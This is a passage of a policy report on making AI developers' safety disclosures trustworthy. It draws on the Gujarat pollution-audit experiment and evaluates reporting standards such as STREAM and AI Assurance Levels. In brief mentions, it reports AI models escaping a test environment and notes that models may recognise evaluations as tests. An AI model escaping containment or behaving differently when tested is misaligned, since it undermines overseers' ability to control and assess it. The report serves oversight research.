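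Penalties can discourage both careless and careful developers from making a claim. Suppose that without penalties, 40 of 50 careful developers and 30 of 50 careless ones claim to have tested the final version of their model. The claim's likelihood ratio is only 1.3. Penalties then persuade all but 2 of the careless developers to drop the claim, but 20 careful ones also drop it on legal advice. With 20 careful and 2 careless developers still making the claim, the ratio rises to 10. Someone who guessed that every developer making the claim was careful and every other developer careless would now be right about 68 of the 100, up from 60. But if only 5 careful developers and no careless ones still made the claim, that person would be right about only 55, even though every developer making the claim was careful.

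Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguous wording can help a developer accused of breaking its framework, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made the wording ambiguous on purpose. Many frameworks contained phrases such as "may consider" before SB 53 took effect, so liability can't be the only cause of vague wording. Researchers could compare how specific each developer's documents were before and after January 2026, but with so few developers the result would be uncertain.

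### Telling the government instead of the public

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The nonprofit, whose members include AI companies and advocacy groups, reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organizations tell the public. People can now learn more than ever about how AI is used, but not how often harms and serious incidents occur. Even the leading organizations had made only moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the rest limited progress.

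There is a good case for keeping some reports confidential. Developers can give officials details that would help attackers or competitors if published. Developers may also be franker, because in Frankel and Kartik's model, a document becomes less informative when more people base decisions on it. Officials who receive reports from every developer can compare them, which customers of the companies in the Delve case could not do.

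But confidential reports help the public only if officials read them critically and act on them. New York City required employers to post their audits, which helped students check 391 employers and helped the comptroller show that the city had missed violations. Outsiders can't check the assessments that developers send to California in confidence. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the serious incidents reported to it, but it won't name the companies, so customers can't use the summary to choose between developers.

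In the meantime, a developer's silence is hard to interpret. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped a test environment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or decided not to mention them.

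## Which design features keep a disclosure informative?

Disclosures stay informative mainly when someone checks them and the producer doesn't control the checker. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which measured both what the auditors reported and how much the factories polluted.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost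 about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
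- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover a real audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

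Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were just below the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the engineers' readings.

The next table covers all the pollutants. The likelihood ratios come from the study's figures and assume that auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit.

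| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

A pass was nearly worthless as evidence under the old rules but fairly strong evidence under the new ones. Auditors who worked under both reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest auditors joining the program.

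Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved, since it seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation but usually did so when pollution exceeded 10 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

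Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The changes may also depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without working harder if nobody checked them, and repeat measurements would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

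The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Its design would also be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can remeasure smoke with standard equipment, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would misbehave. Dozens of audit firms took part in Gujarat, while AI has so few qualified evaluators that assigning them at random would change little.

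### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

A developer that waits to see a test result before deciding what it means can usually find a reassuring interpretation. The best evidence for deciding beforehand is observational. Psychologists confirmed their hypotheses far less often when journals accepted their papers before the results existed.

AI developers rarely commit themselves in this way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge for models released in spring 2025. None of the companies specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

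A test's format can matter as much as its pass mark. OpenAI gave its model o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which makes the test, later required both models to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not broken any rule. But readers of that report could not have known that o3 might have improved in a way the easier format didn't show.

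Setting a pass mark in advance costs little money, but the developer may have to defend a bad choice. A careless developer could run the test privately first, then announce a pass mark it knows its model will meet. This is harder if the developer must register the pass mark with an outsider, who then runs the test with questions the developer hasn't seen.

### Measuring outcomes, without warning

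ISO auditors mostly examine procedures, but engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. They also came unannounced, whereas plants knew the dates of their regular audits and could run their filters properly for a day.

A few checks are also more effective when they are unpredictable. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of being remeasured, an auditor who invents 10 readings has an 11% chance of avoiding all checks. An AI evaluator could similarly rerun a few randomly chosen tests from a system card, or ask for all the transcripts from a randomly chosen week.

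The outcomes people care about most, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, are too rare to count, so evaluators must rely on smaller incidents. A developer can keep the reported number of these low by not looking for them. Changing the test questions stops developers from training models on them but makes results harder to compare from year to year. Even when a test surprises the developer, the model may still recognize it as a test.

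### Scores, and how much weight to give them

A pass mark gives producers a reason to aim for a result that barely passes, like many of the readings in Gujarat. Exact scores let readers see which producers barely passed. But the old rules in Gujarat already required auditors to report exact numbers, and many auditors apparently made them up. The numbers still helped expose the problem, because suspiciously many were just below the limit.

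Exact scores can also discourage producers from taking part. Frankel and Kartik cite theoretical work by Harbaugh and Rasmusen on how broader grades can increase participation in voluntary schemes. A mediocre developer might accept a grade of "satisfactory" but refuse to let anyone publish a score of 61 out of 100. Detailed scores are therefore probably safer in compulsory schemes.

Readers can also keep a measure informative by relying on it less. Frankel and Kartik show this with the model of quality and gaming skill described earlier. With the stakes set at 1, we can compare how badly readers misjudge producers when they give the document different weights.

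| Weight on the document | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 1 (ignore differences in gaming skill) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (the best use of the documents that producers issue in response) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (the best weight to commit to in advance) | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, readers make the best use of the documents they have. If they lower the weight slightly, they use each document slightly less well, but all producers have less reason to inflate their documents. The gain from more honest documents is larger than the loss until the weight reaches 0.59.

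If readers give the documents a weight of 0.59, the documents are so informative that readers would do better to use 0.74. Producers who expect readers to switch will go back to inflating. An insurer also couldn't hold to 0.59 alone, because a competitor that used 0.74 would judge the same developers more accurately. A regulator could commit to the lower weight by writing it into its rules, for example by limiting how much a good safety report reduces the number of inspections.

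This result is theoretical, although Frankel and Kartik mention a field experiment by other economists that supports a related method. It also relies on their assumption that the effort behind a good document is mostly for show.

### Publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify. Evaluators should therefore focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. This would also help developers, who learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents that seldom give enough detail to copy those methods. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from building AI quickly, could also join the debate.

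A published score can be hard to interpret without a relevant comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and came close on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it was performing at or near expert level.

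*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for AI models. Three organizations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same mathematics test, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Such gaps are difficult to explain without knowing how each organization ran the test. Yet 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported results, the developers published none of the basic settings, while the outsiders published 17% of them on average.

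Publishing everything isn't possible. Even Cotra's employer, METR, described its methods but withheld its prompts and code when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. One compromise is to show sensitive details to an independent body that publishes a statement about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, accepts such statements. But readers again have to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence, so the compromise is only as good as that body. No experiment seems to have compared publishing evidence with publishing a verdict, so this recommendation rests on argument and on cases like these.

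### Penalties and end dates

Gujarat had severe penalties for false reports, but auditors still wrote them because they were unlikely to get caught. Suppose a false safety claim is worth $200,000 to a developer. A $1 million fine will deter it only if the developer expects at least a 20% chance of having to pay. Regulators with small maximum fines could therefore gain a lot by spending more on detection.

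Penalties for false reports can also discourage testing. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that discouraging false reports often conflicts with encouraging informative tests. A developer that can't hide a bad result may prefer a weak test, or no test at all. A law against false statements would therefore work better if it also required specific tests.

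A true statement can also become misleading with age. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

An entire badge can also remain in use after it stops being useful. *Psychological Science* kept its preregistration badge for ten years, though it had been a weak signal from the beginning. A new scheme could set a date for comparing holders with non-holders and end if the holders were no better. It could continue if non-holders had caught up, since the badge might still be useful as a minimum standard. Certifiers who earn fees from the scheme would have reason to defend it, so someone else should make the comparison. No experiment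 has tested end dates, so the case for them rests on observations of schemes like the *Psychological Science* badge.

### Which AI proposal could become the next checklist?

STREAM is the most likely to become a checklist that developers learn to fill in. Its 28 criteria cover details such as how many questions a test contained and whether the model's safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by making the criteria specific. For example, a developer has to state what experience the question-writers had, not just describe in general terms how it developed the test.

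They also wanted the standard to require little work beyond running a rigorous test. By Spence's reasoning, this is a good feature because the report then takes careful developers much less work than it takes careless ones.

At present, a report that met the whole standard would stand out. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies met, even partly, seven of the 23 criteria that could apply to a single test (some of the 28 are alternatives). For any one test, Google DeepMind met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, counting partial successes, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, but they asked the companies to comment on the scores.

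This advantage may not last. STREAM comes with a template, model answers and a public scoring guide, so a language model could easily produce a report that looks complete. The standard doesn't require anyone to compare the report with the test records. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the tests it describes are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A regulator could overlook that warning and require a minimum score.

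*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar checklist for the context of an audit, including the auditors' resources and whether anyone reviewed their work. Readers could use this information to interpret red-team statements, which often leave it out. But an auditor who depends on the developer could fill in every field and still be lenient.

Evaluation Cards avoid some of these problems because software compiles them from results that are already public. Reuel and colleagues deliberately don't give grades or pass marks, but they still warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. A developer could clear one of the warnings on most cards by publishing two settings.

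The cards' most useful feature shows when different organizations get different scores for the same model on the same test. It is harder to game and resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where the software could compare organizations. However, 98% of model-test pairs had results from only one party.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which are more likely to end up like ISO certificates than like checklists. The four levels describe how thoroughly auditors have verified a developer's claims. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

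Of the four proposals, this one most resembles the Gujarat reforms. It would prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and create a body that could discipline bad auditors. But it leaves open who should pay the auditors, which the Gujarat reforms also changed. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from greater demand for audits.

The levels could easily mislead people because they don't measure safety. A level 2 audit might find serious problems, and the developer could still advertise that it had undergone one. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". One safeguard would be to make companies publish the main findings wherever they mention the level.

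### Rewriting a safety claim

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "We rigorously tested the model for biological risks and found that it does not give novices meaningful help." A careless developer could write this in a minute. It would find the following version much harder to produce:

> Before the test, we registered a pass mark with a government institute that we neither chose nor paid. We would conclude that the model can't solve laboratory problems as well as a biology graduate only if it scored below 50%, the graduates' average. On May 4 the institute gave the release version, with its safeguards off, 400 questions we had never seen. The model scored 41% (95% confidence interval: 36–46%). The institute keeps the transcripts and has published 10 of the questions with the model's answers. It can repeat the test without warning and publish the result. If the model scores 50% or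 more in any repeat, we will withdraw this conclusion and restrict laboratory help within seven days. The conclusion expires when we change the model or on November 4, whichever comes first.

The new claim is longer but narrower. It covers one skill a novice might need, because a test of laboratory problems can't show whether a model is safe in general. The table shows why each part is hard to fake and how good the evidence for it is.

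| Part of the claim | What a careless developer would have to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer neither chose nor paid the institute | Win over the institute | Experiment, but only as part of the Gujarat bundle |
| The institute tests the model itself and can return without warning | Keep a specially prepared model ready | Experiment, as part of the same bundle |
| The developer registered the pass mark first | Guess the score, or get a lax pass mark accepted | Observation |
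| The claim gives an exact score | Invent a number that the institute could contradict | Theory and observation |
| The institute has published some of the evidence | Fake answers that others could check | Argument and observation |
| The developer must withdraw the conclusion after a bad result | Break a specific public promise | Theory and observation |
| The conclusion has an end date | Keep using it after everyone can see that it has lapsed | Observation |

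Frankel and Kartik's advice to give a document less weight is meant for readers, so it doesn't belong in the claim. Only theory supports this advice.

A careful developer whose model scored 70% couldn't make this claim. It could instead publish the same details and explain the safeguards it had added, which would be just as good a sign of care. A careless developer could still volunteer only for tests it expected its model to pass, so the institute would also have to choose which risks to test.
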